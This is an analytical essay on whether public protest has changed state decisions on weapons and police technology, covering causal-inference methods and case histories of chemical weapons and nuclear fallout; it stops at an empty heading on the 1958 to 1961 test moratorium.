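# When public protest has changed military and police technology, from poison gas to frontier AI

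## How to tell whether a protest changed a government's decision

Since the First World War, people outside government have campaigned against technologies that armed forces and police wanted, including poison gas, nuclear weapons, armed drones and, more recently, crime-forecasting software, facial recognition and cameras that read licence plates. Since about 2023, similar campaigns have targeted frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building stronger ones. Some of these technologies disappeared or came under legal limits. Others went into service as planned, and a few returned years after a government had given them up. Historians and social scientists disagree about how much of this the protesters caused, and much of their disagreement is about method.

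Protest here means public collective pressure from outside government, including marches, petitions, civil disobedience, packed council hearings, strikes and boycotts. A scientist's private letter to a minister is not protest, but campaigns often combine the two kinds of pressure in an inside-outside strategy, in which protesters work alongside experts, officials or legislators who share some of their aims. *Protest and Policy in the Iraq, Nuclear Freeze and Vietnam Peace Movements* (Cortright, 2025) traces this strategy through three American campaigns.

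### Steps, vetoes and outcomes

A state adopts a technology in steps: research, testing, purchase, deployment, use and, where there is a contract, renewal. Somebody has to agree to each step, and a person or body that can stop one alone is a decision-maker with a veto. A city council can decline to renew a police contract, a parliament can withhold money, and a government can refuse to host an ally's missiles. Courts and suppliers sometimes hold a veto too. Some of these decision-makers are much easier for protesters to reach than others. The political scientist David Meyer observes in *How to Save the World* that American state and local officials have no direct means of changing nuclear weapons policy, and that judges and even members of Congress generally have indirect influence at most. By contrast, a police department that wants cameras may need approval from a local council that meets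 in public.

Five outcomes cover what can happen to the technology.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The state goes ahead as planned | NATO placed new nuclear missiles in Europe in the 1980s despite a large movement against them |
| Delay | The state goes ahead later | President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation, in 1978; President Reagan ordered it in 1981 |
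| Relocation or redesign | The state moves or alters the technology | After the test ban treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons underground |
| Restriction | A rule limits how much, where or for what the state may use it | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 tightly limited missiles built to shoot down other missiles |
| Cancellation | The state gives it up | Sweden abandoned its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s |

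The scale classifies outcomes regardless of their cause, and a case may fit more than one row. The 1963 treaty was a restriction in law but largely a relocation in practice. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after ratification, though not in the atmosphere. Duration also matters, because a moratorium (a temporary halt by law or by choice) can lapse within a year. A cancellation may have little effect if the agency then buys another product that does the same job, a problem called substitution.

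### Why the order of events proves little

If a government drops a missile a year after crowds march against it, the marches may be the reason. But governments also drop weapons that nobody marched against, because the cost has doubled, the weapon does not work, or a newer system has made it obsolete.

A harder problem is that protest and policy change can share a cause. In Meyer's account of the movements against nuclear weapons, mass mobilisation generally follows a split among elites. Experts keep their disagreements inside government as long as each faction expects to be heard, but a faction that expects to lose seeks public support. A government whose experts disagree is also more likely to change its policy even without protest.

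Comparing places with and without protests can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. In it, 200 cities are considering a police drone, half with divided councils and half with united ones. Divided councils reject the drone 40% of the time and united councils 10% of the time, whether or not there is a protest. Protesters turn out in 80 of the divided cities and 10 of the united ones. Of the 90 cities with protests, 33 (37%) reject the drone, compared with 17 of the 110 cities without protests (15%). Protest seems to have more than doubled the chance of rejection, but only because most protests took place in cities with divided councils, which reject the drone more often anyway.

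The counterfactual effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a weapons programme has a 50% chance of cancellation with protest and a 20% chance without it, the protest raises the chance by 30 percentage points. Among 100 such programmes facing protest, 50 would be cancelled, and 20 of those would have been cancelled anyway, assuming that protest never causes a programme to survive. Even a protest this powerful therefore causes only three in five of the cancellations that follow it, and it fails half the time. This makes one success or failure weak evidence about protest in general. The effect can also be negative, if a protest drives voters or officials towards the other side. Nobody can directly observe the chance of cancellation without protest, so probabilities for real campaigns, such as those Harrison has put forward in the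 debate over AI protest, rely on judgement.

Observers can also underestimate a protest's effect. Movements ask for far more than they get, so their members may see a treaty as a defeat even though it would not have existed without them. Meyer adds that when a movement prevents something worse, it can look afterwards as if nothing happened. Concessions also shrink the movement that won them, because people go home once the authorities appear to be dealing with the problem, and a later observer sees a modest policy change and a faded campaign. The assessment also depends on how far back the observer looks. The march at Selma, Alabama, preceded the Voting Rights Act of 1965 by months, but it built on a bus boycott, a Supreme Court ruling and nearly twenty years of planned litigation.

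### Archives, comparisons and rain

Historians try to establish what officials feared at the time. A cabinet minute in which a minister warns that demonstrations will cost the government an election is good evidence, especially if the minister disliked the demonstrators and the decision came soon afterwards. Memoirs are weaker evidence, because political leaders seldom credit protest for anything, least of all on national security, and tend to present a change of policy as their own achievement, sometimes one they secured in spite of the activists. Meyer therefore prefers to infer a movement's influence by following military doctrine, spending, weapons programmes, arms control and presidential rhetoric over the years and looking for shifts that are hard to explain without the movement. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the analyst considering all the other plausible explanations,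 and some are likely to be missed if the programme was secret.

Where many places face the same choice, researchers can compare those that had protests with similar places that did not. But a town with a big rally probably held different opinions to begin with. To avoid this problem, researchers can use a natural experiment, in which something nearly random made some protests larger than others. Gelman (2017), a statistician, published a correspondent's simple example in which two identical places plan the same rally, but rain falls on one of them and fewer people turn up there. If the two places later vote differently, the smaller crowd is a reasonable explanation, because the weather did not depend on anyone's politics.

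In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared rainy and dry counties to estimate the effect of rallies by the Tea Party, an American conservative movement. It held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the day income tax returns were due, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. The study counted 588 counties as rainy because they got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, and the other 2,170 as dry. The two groups had voted much alike in 2006 and 2008, and the economists adjusted for how often it usually rains in each county in April. In the 2010 congressional elections, the share of the population voting Republican averaged 15% and was about one percentage point higher in the dry counties. Dividing the extra votes by the extra attendance gives roughly 12 additional Republican votes for each additional protester.

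Sitting members of Congress from rained-on districts also voted less conservatively in 2010. They scored 3.2 to 4.3 points lower on the American Conservative Union's 100-point scale, a gap equal to about one of the 24 votes that the group scored that year. A crowd that is small because of rain isn't evidence of local opinion, so Madestam and colleagues doubt that members were simply treating the size of the rallies as a poll. They think the rallies worked by bringing together people who went on to build local groups. As a check, they repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no date produced a combined effect as large. They concede that the figure of 12 votes holds only if rain acted through attendance alone, and that rain may also have dampened the mood of those who came or affected whether the press covered the event.

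Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, separating nonviolent protests from those in which the protesters used violence. Among counties that were at least 90% white, those within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest during the two years before a presidential election moved about 1.6 points towards the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights. Counties near violent protests moved 2.2 to 5.4 points away from them. Wasow also studied the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, using rain in the week after the killing as a source of chance variation in where violent protests happened. By this estimate, violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in heavily white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few or no such protests,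 had no detectable relation to the vote.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since ordinary comparisons of counties put the loss at under two points. Wasow assumed a loss of about two points and simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, who lost the actual election to Richard Nixon, won about three quarters of the simulations. Protest seems to have affected votes through news coverage. Front pages carried the words "civil rights" when nonviolent protest rose and "riots" when violence did, and the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963. It is unclear how well these findings apply to other periods. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei interviewed about the study, cautioned that racial politics today differ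 broadly from those of the 1960s and that the destruction then was on a different scale.

A study that uses rain as a substitute for random assignment assumes that rain affects the outcome only through protest attendance. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon later reviewed 289 social science studies and found 194 possible violations of this assumption. If one study shows that rain changes protest attendance and others show that it changes other things, each of those things is a possible second route, so the studies undermine each other. According to a summary by PoliSciData, side effects of a plausible size would often be enough to overturn published results. The checks on other dates give Madestam's and Wasow's findings some protection, because they make it unlikely that rain in general changes votes. They do not rule out a second route on the day of the protest, such as press coverage.

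The most extensive recent study, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* by Gethin and Pons (2024), points to smaller effects. They examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to climate. They compared the country before and after each wave began, and counties with more protest against counties with less. The waves prompted a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting or legislation. Size did not help much, even for the Women's March of January 2017, which drew over four million people. Gethin and Pons (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, that online interest typically fell back to its old level within two weeks.

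The exception was the Black Lives Matter wave of 2020, which raised support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. Even there, it is hard to separate the effect of the marches from that of their trigger event, the accident, leak or scandal that suddenly makes something a public issue. The trigger in 2020 was the police killing of George Floyd, which people across the country saw on video whether or not anyone marched in their county. Comparing counties with and without marches deals with that problem, but it misses any effect the marches had through national news.

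Organisation may explain why the Tea Party rallies did so much more than most of these protests. The 2009 rallies launched a movement that then raised money and worked on elections, whereas Gethin and Pons describe many recent protests as spontaneous and short of stable leadership. The Brookings Institution commentary *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) also concludes that organisation matters, and adds that protest needs legislative work beside it. That is plausible, but comparing one movement with 14 others cannot show that organisation made the difference.

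All of these studies also measure outcomes, mostly votes and opinions, that are only indirectly related to decisions about weapons. They need hundreds of places to compare, but the United States made only one decision on the neutron bomb, and there is no equivalent case without protests. For national weapons programmes, the evidence will mostly be archives and inference. Comparison is more promising for police technology, because many councils decide on nearly the same contract.

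### Disruption, broad support and the openness of the state

The best-known attempt to count success is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which studied a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. According to Fuller's summary, 49% of them succeeded, meaning they obtained most or all of the new advantages they sought, and groups that split into factions did worse. Random sampling was an improvement on studying famous victories, but the success rate doesn't show how much difference the groups made, because some might have got what they wanted without doing anything.

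Gamson also found that "unruly" groups, those willing to use violence, did better than peaceful ones. Richard Cloward and Frances Fox Piven argued in 1971 that mass unrest wins concessions because elites hope concessions will end it. Others argue that movements win by gaining broad support and allies, which disorder puts at risk. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones, and Wasow's results for 1968 also support this view. Wasow notes that Gamson's data stop in 1945, before television could show riots to people at home, and that Gamson thought violence might work only where the public already partly excused it.

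Distinguishing disruption from violence resolves much of the disagreement. A sit-in, a strike or a blockade can inflict losses without hurting anyone. The political scientist Joseph Luders, whose work Wasow cites, explains why some local civil rights campaigns won and others lost by the losses they inflicted on businesses and politicians. Gethin and Pons likewise interpret the 2020 protests as a sign that rule-breaking protest achieves more than orderly demonstration, and they found backlash only where protests turned violent. Disruption short of violence can still lose a movement the support of allies inside an institution. In a study of American universities that Wasow also cites, more disruptive protests made it harder for sympathetic administrators to support the movement's demands.

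Herbert Kitschelt emphasized the role of the state instead. In 1986 he compared the movements against nuclear power stations in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, looking at how open each country's institutions were to new demands and how capable they were of carrying out policy. Swedish and American opponents could work through parties, hearings and courts. The French and West German states were more closed, and opponents there turned more readily to site occupations and confrontation. The French state was able to carry out its policy and kept building. West Germany conceded little in principle, but its government had less control over licensing and the courts, and construction stalled. On this view, the same march can lead to cancellation in one country, delay in another and no change in a third. But four countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways that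 bear on the result, such as France having little oil or gas of its own.

Campaigners often use a simpler rule, based on Chenoweth's observation that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population took an active part at its peak. Chenoweth has since named exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising. The data, as an article on the website Resilience explains, cover civil resistance aimed at regime change between 1900 and 2006. Rulers fall when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying, and an enormous crowd makes this more likely. But a nine-member council can end a facial recognition contract with five votes, which a few dozen determined residents might secure. Almost no national campaign can reach the threshold, since 3.5% of Americans is about 12 million people, roughly three times the turnout at the Women's March. There is also no reason to think that a president who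 holds the only veto over a missile would give way at that number. Even for dictatorships, the figure describes a small set of very large campaigns, and some of them may have grown so large because the regime was already collapsing, the same problem that a divided council presents on a smaller scale.

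## Chemical weapons, 1915 to 2023

In April 1915 the German army released chlorine gas from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium, reportedly killing 5,000 Allied soldiers and injuring 10,000. Germany had agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use asphyxiating gases in war. Over the following century, opponents of chemical weapons fought over four issues: the use of gas in battle; American testing, shipping and spraying in the Vietnam years; a new generation of nerve gas; and how to destroy the old stocks.

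### The Geneva Protocol and the Second World War

The United States set up a Chemical Warfare Service in 1918. According to the History News Network, General Amos Fries, who became its chief in 1920, knew that most people thought gas was the most horrible way to fight and argued in 1919 that they were wrong. Fries ran a publicity campaign to save the service from being disbanded, and it became a permanent part of the army in 1920.

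The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which grew out of a women's congress at The Hague in the same month as the attack at Ypres, campaigned against chemical weapons. One of its American members, Harriet Connor Brown, asked Congress in 1921 and 1922 to abolish the Chemical Warfare Service. In 1924 three European members founded a committee to recruit scientists and inform the public. But according to *How Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign against Chemical Warfare?* (Sobek 2001), the League generally thought it futile to oppose only one weapon, and it used the fear of gas mainly to win support for general disarmament.

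Governments were willing to sign treaties against gas warfare. In 1922 the US Senate approved without dissent a treaty on submarines that also prohibited the use of gas in war. The treaty never took effect because France objected to the submarine clauses, according to a treaty history by NTI, an organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. France suggested banning its use instead, and governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June. The Protocol had no means of enforcement and let countries make and store chemical weapons. Many countries also reserved the right to retaliate, so in effect it banned only first use.

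An American president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so 33 of the 96 senators could block the Geneva Protocol. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history, describes an opposing lobby of Fries, the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups, including the American Legion. They argued that gas was humane, that it shortened wars and that no treaty could control a known weapon. EBSCO's *Geneva Protocol Is Signed* notes that President Calvin Coolidge supported the treaty, but its Senate backers withdrew it after one day of debate in 1926 because they feared defeat. WILPF published *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?*, a pamphlet asking the public to press for ratification, in about 1927, when the treaty went back to committee, where it stayed for twenty years.

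The Senate had accepted the same wording on gas in 1922, only four years earlier, and there is no sign that the public had become less opposed to gas since then. But chemists and veterans had now organised against the ban, and its supporters had no comparable organisation. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1922 gas clause was a small part of a wider agreement on naval disarmament. Still, it suggests that widespread public revulsion had little influence on senators when only opponents of the ban were lobbying them. Sobek credits WILPF with influencing public opinion and, through it, the customs of war. That influence is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of the war itself.

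Most of the major powers had ratified the Protocol by 1939, and none of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe. Public feeling probably doesn't explain most of this restraint. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937, both against enemies with little ability to retaliate in kind. The German government murdered prisoners with gas in extermination camps but did not use it against Allied armies. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points to practical reasons. Germany lacked deliverable forms of many of the latest agents, its early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials ran short. Fear of Allied retaliation also had a significant influence, at least on the armed forces.

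Public opinion probably mattered more in the United States. President Roosevelt held that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and the National WWII Museum attributes American restraint in the Pacific partly to public opposition. It also notes that military planners considered the proposals to use gas tactically unsound. These explanations may be connected, because an army that doesn't expect permission to use a weapon has less reason to prepare for it. American presidents observed the Protocol without ratifying it, and the military acquired no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937, according to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. The revulsion of the 1920s could therefore have made gas less practical in the 1940s, though fear of retaliation explains more of the pattern across countries.

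### Nixon's decision and the herbicide campaign

In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the army tested nerve gas in the open air. The incident triggered public scrutiny. Early in 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began to question the whole programme publicly, and newspapers took up his questions. One editorial writer, cited in the chronology CBW Events, asked why the army's precautions had failed in Utah. In July a leak on Okinawa, a Japanese island under American rule, sickened more than 20 US soldiers and, as Mitchell recounts, revealed that the US was secretly storing chemical weapons abroad. By then the Sentinel missile defence system had also made military technology a local political issue.

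President Nixon had already ordered a review. On 30 April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had written to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he was increasingly concerned about the weapons programmes, national policy and "our public posture". An editorial note to *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), which ordered the review, quotes the remark. The Okinawa leak came too late to have prompted the review, but Dugway and the criticism that followed could have.

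Diplomacy added to the pressure. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the delegation would be in difficulty without a settled policy. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, which summarises the review's papers, also records that the Defense Department submitted its contribution late, even though Laird had asked for the review. The National Security Council discussed the final report on 18 November, and Nixon announced the decision a week later. WILPF helped organise an international conference against these weapons in London on 21 to 23 November, too late to affect the Council's discussion.

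The report before the council, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), stressed that chemical and biological weapons differed in ways that mattered for policy, and Nixon treated them separately. He gave up biological weapons altogether, keeping only defensive research, but his decision on chemical weapons was much narrower. Under the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States kept its lethal chemical weapons to deter and retaliate against a chemical attack. It reaffirmed that it would not use them first and extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals, but not to tear gas or herbicides, the two kinds of chemical that American forces were using in Vietnam. It also undertook to send the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate.

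Public pressure best explains why the government reviewed its policy in 1969, for the first time in more than fifteen years. The armed forces kept everything they were using and their means of retaliation, so military needs better explain the terms. Biological weapons were easier to give up because they act slowly and unpredictably, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them for deterrence. The protests did influence one clause, which allowed the United States to keep its existing overseas stocks without further consultation, except on Okinawa. Even there, Washington also had a diplomatic motive, because it was negotiating the island's return to Japan.

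Protest had more direct effects on transport and disposal. In 1969 the army planned to send old gas munitions across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic, and members of Congress and people along the route objected. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) noted that laws of 1969 and 1970 put conditions on the transport, open-air testing and disposal of chemical weapons. The army scaled back its plan, but in August 1970, after federal courts had declined to intervene, it sank a ship carrying nerve gas rockets off Florida. Residents of the Pacific Northwest also did not want Okinawa's munitions brought to the United States, and in June 1970 the Senate voted to forbid spending on shipping them there. In 1971 the army moved them to Johnston Atoll, an American island in the Pacific. On the outcome scale, this counts as a relocation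 won by Okinawa's residents.

The campaign against herbicides took longer. American aircraft sprayed forests to expose enemy positions and sprayed crops to deprive the enemy of food. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition asking President Johnson to stop the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam, including herbicides and tear gas. Scientists also advised officials and testified to Congress, and the 1970 law required the National Academy of Sciences to study the effects of herbicides. In December 1970 the White House announced that it was phasing out the spraying. Secretary of State William Rogers wanted to go faster, and in *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), a memorandum of 11 February, he urged Nixon to stop all use of herbicides in Vietnam at once to win over the Senate. American forces carried out no herbicide operations after 1 May 1971, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military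 Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1971), although they still had authority to clear vegetation around bases.

By then the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was refusing to advance the Protocol unless Nixon accepted that it covered tear gas and herbicides. State Department officials predicted that the treaty would fail with Nixon's interpretation, would probably fail if the committee added the two agents against his wishes, and would almost certainly pass if he gave way. The president and the committee could therefore each stop ratification, and the deadlock lasted until 1974.

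Military advice is easier to distinguish from political pressure in the papers from these years than in those of 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, valued herbicides for reducing ambushes and destroying enemy crops, but some American officials in Vietnam reported that destroying crops damaged the effort to win over the rural population. The 1971 group acknowledged that heavy use of herbicides could reduce public support at home and abroad. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary's office still strongly recommended keeping the option to use both agents first. The State Department and the arms control agency recommended giving it up, except for limited uses such as riot control and clearing base perimeters.

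Kissinger proposed a compromise to President Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Only four of the Protocol's 98 parties agreed with the American interpretation, and 52 expressly rejected it. The deadlock was also holding up the new treaty against biological weapons. Ford renounced the first use of herbicides, except around bases, and of tear gas, except in defensive situations to save lives. The United States ratified the Protocol in January 1975. The senators' refusal was a main reason Ford overrode military advice. The petitions probably helped make herbicides an issue for those senators, but the concession also gave up little by 1974, because American troops had left Vietnam and the spraying had stopped three years earlier.

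### Nerve gas and the road to a treaty

The United States had made no chemical weapons since 1969, and President Reagan wanted to resume production with binary weapons. These hold two chemicals that form nerve gas only when they mix, which makes them safer to store and move than older munitions. Congress had to authorise the money, and the votes were close. In June 1983 the House of Representatives refused the funds. In July Vice-President George Bush broke a tie in the Senate to authorise $130 million for artillery shells and a bomb called Bigeye, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*. NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas* reported that Bush broke another tie, 46 to 46, that November.

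The House opposed new production for three years before voting for it in June 1985, by 229 to 196 (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Congress attached conditions, and in August 1986 the House voted by 210 to 209 to delay procurement until October 1987 (Voteview, *99th Congress > House > Vote 750*, 1986). The two chambers then compromised on limited production. The House upheld the compromise by 230 to 191 in May 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*), and production began that December.

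Because the margin was one vote, almost any influence could have been decisive. Peace groups, including WILPF, lobbied against nerve gas, but members of Congress had other reasons to vote no. Bigeye had serious technical faults, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, advised the Pentagon to fix them before preparing for production (Los Angeles Times editorial, 1986). European allies had also rejected the weapons. Nobody has shown that protest changed the deciding votes, so the case is better evidence of a divided legislature's influence than of a protest movement's.

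In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and start destroying their stocks. *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor that month, credited Congress with stopping a new generation of weapons, which is only partly right because Congress had allowed some production in 1987. Supporters of binary weapons could argue instead that Moscow came to terms only after the Americans had begun to rearm. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s and better relations between the superpowers also made a wider ban more attractive to governments.

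The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. Members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and must destroy those they have. They also may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, which narrows the exception that Ford had kept. On the outcome scale, opponents of American binary weapons had won a delay of several years, which the treaty then turned into a cancellation.

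### The incineration dispute

Congress had also required the Pentagon to have an acceptable plan for safely destroying the old stockpile before production of new nerve gas could start. The army had decided in the mid-1980s to burn the weapons where it stored them, at eight sites in the continental United States. Its public meeting in Madison County, Kentucky, home of the Blue Grass Army Depot, drew more people than the meetings at any other site. Some had not known there were chemical weapons nearby. A woman asked what would be left after the weapons burned, and the officials couldn't answer.

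The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) includes a chronology of the dispute. The chronology relies heavily on activists' accounts and on studies sympathetic to them, but it also covers the army's actions and the laws in enough detail to show how the residents won. Craig Williams, a former army translator in Vietnam, became the residents' best-known leader. In 1991 they helped found the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition of people from nine stockpile sites, including Johnston Atoll. Its office was in Berea, a town near the depot.

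At first the Kentuckians wanted the army to send the weapons elsewhere, perhaps to Utah. The coalition's Utah members objected, and the coalition decided that no community should have to take another's weapons. It asked the army to destroy each stockpile where it was, without burning it, by a method that would contain the waste. Protesters at every site could then make the same demand, and members of Congress from several states could support it together. The new demand also required the protesters to learn enough chemistry to argue for an alternative to burning.

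Rising costs helped the activists. In 1985 the army had expected the programme to cost $1.7 billion, but by 1995 the estimate had grown so much that Congress was turning against it. Williams told Wood (1995), a reporter in Kentucky, that he had not seen the army so reluctant to defend its plans in ten years. In 1996 Congress froze construction money for the plants at Blue Grass and at Pueblo, Colorado, and ordered the Pentagon to demonstrate at least two alternatives to incineration. According to the National Academies, the pressure on the army came largely from the activists. Rising costs, the main rival explanation for the freeze, don't explain why Congress ordered a search for alternatives instead of just cutting the budget.

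The new programme began in 1997 with a dialogue among 32 people from the affected communities and states, who met 13 times over five years. They helped set the technical and social criteria for comparing methods. Four participants then signed confidentiality agreements so they could watch the closed sessions in which officials ranked the technologies. These four had no vote, but they could tell the others whether the officials had applied the agreed criteria. In the Department of Defense's report on the technology demonstrations, the programme's manager, Michael Parker, called public involvement critical. The department chose chemical neutralisation for Colorado in 2002 and for Kentucky in 2003.

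Neutralisation breaks down the agent with hot water or a caustic solution and leaves a liquid waste called hydrolysate. At Pueblo, Colorado, microbes then digested the waste. The plan at Blue Grass, Kentucky, was to treat it with supercritical water oxidation, which destroys organic compounds in water at very high temperature and pressure. The redesign the residents had won covered only a small part of the arsenal. Pueblo held about 8% of it and Blue Grass about 2%, according to Defense Media Network's *ACWA Program*. The army burned most of the rest at other sites, despite the coalition's opposition.

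Some of the risk also moved to people with less influence. The army had neutralised nerve agent at a depot in Newport, Indiana, and wanted to send the resulting waste (hydrolysate) away for treatment. Communities in Ohio and Delaware resisted with support from the coalition, which also went to court. The waste finally went to an incinerator in Port Arthur, Texas. Residents there objected too, but one of the Kentucky leaders said they "did not have political clout".

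By January 2012 the United States had destroyed nearly 90% of its stockpile, but the Pueblo plant did not start work until March 2015. According to the contractor Parsons, Pueblo finished on 22 June 2023 and workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition on 7 July. The two sites finished about eleven years after the others. Officials quoted by the Department of War attributed the slower pace to neutralisation, a more complicated process. The protest probably caused much of this delay, but not necessarily all of it. In Kentucky, X-rays suggested that about 60% of the mustard gas shells would not drain, and the army and residents took two and a half years to agree to destroy them with explosive technology.

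Waiting was also dangerous. In 2008 the residents' own representatives accepted a single shipment of waste from Blue Grass to Port Arthur because deteriorating containers of nerve agent had become an urgent risk. How much the protest added to the cost of disposal is harder to estimate than the delay. The whole programme cost tens of billions of dollars, but its budget was far above the original estimate even before Congress ordered the army to look for alternatives.

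## Nuclear fallout, the test ban and Sweden's bomb, 1954 to 1968

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world, whereas a nerve gas leak threatened only people near a depot or a transport route. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons, equivalent to 8 million tons of TNT. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, gives the actual yield as 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Some 5,000 square miles became dangerously radioactive.

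Fallout came down on four inhabited islands and on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles from the test site, all outside the danger zone that the Americans had declared. The islanders and the boat's 23 crewmen fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the tests, insisted that the boat must have been inside the zone. The historian Lawrence Wittner (2012) recounts in *How Japan Learned About* that Strauss privately called the boat a "Red spy outfit" and went on suggesting this after the CIA had rejected the idea.

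In May women in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began a petition to ban hydrogen bombs and carried it in their shopping baskets. Wittner puts the total at 32 million signatures by 1955, about a third of the population. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* gives 20 million by the end of that year, which is still about a fifth. The signers had no vote on American tests and could influence them only indirectly, through Washington's need for Japan as an ally.

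### Strontium-90 and the Baby Tooth Survey

A large nuclear explosion throws radioactive material into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. One of the most hazardous products is strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years and behaves chemically like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's public leaflet *Baby Tooth Survey* explained how it reaches people. Plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and some of it passes into their milk. A child who drinks the milk builds the strontium into growing bones and teeth, along with the calcium. Rytomaa, who studied baby teeth in Finland, noted that cows filter out about 95% of the strontium in their fodder. Even so, milk is almost the only source of strontium-90 in baby teeth, because infants eat little else.

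The committee, a group of scientists and other citizens in St Louis, Missouri, started the survey in December 1958. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it absorbs while forming, so it permanently records what the child (and, before birth, the mother) ate and drank. Volunteers, mostly women, collected teeth through schools, libraries and drugstores, and each donor got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey had gathered more than 300,000 teeth when it ended in 1969, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. A dental school laboratory, which the US Public Health Service helped to fund, measured the strontium.

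In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal reported the laboratory's results in picocuries per gram of calcium. A picocurie is the amount of radioactivity that produces about two atomic decays a minute. The incisors of children born between 1952 and 1954 averaged 0.45. The average rose to 2.19 for St Louis children born in 1956 and 3.46 for those born in 1958, and peaked at 10.6 for births in late 1963 and early 1964. Strontium-90 in teeth increased nearly linearly with strontium-90 in milk. A bottle-fed child's incisors held about 0.63 times as much, per gram of calcium, as the milk on sale when the teeth were forming.

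The rise from the early 1950s to the peak was therefore about 24-fold. Other accounts give different multiples, including 30 and 50, partly because they start from years when the level was close to zero. Children usually lose their first incisors at six or seven, so the highest readings came years too late to influence the test ban. The survey had not yet begun when the United States decided to stop testing in 1958, so it can't have contributed to that decision, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests it did. But by 1963 it had results, which Eric Reiss, a St Louis physician, presented to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

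The teeth were strong evidence of exposure but not of illness, and several years after the treaty Rosenthal still called the biological effects unknown. The Atomic Energy Commission had denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

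### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

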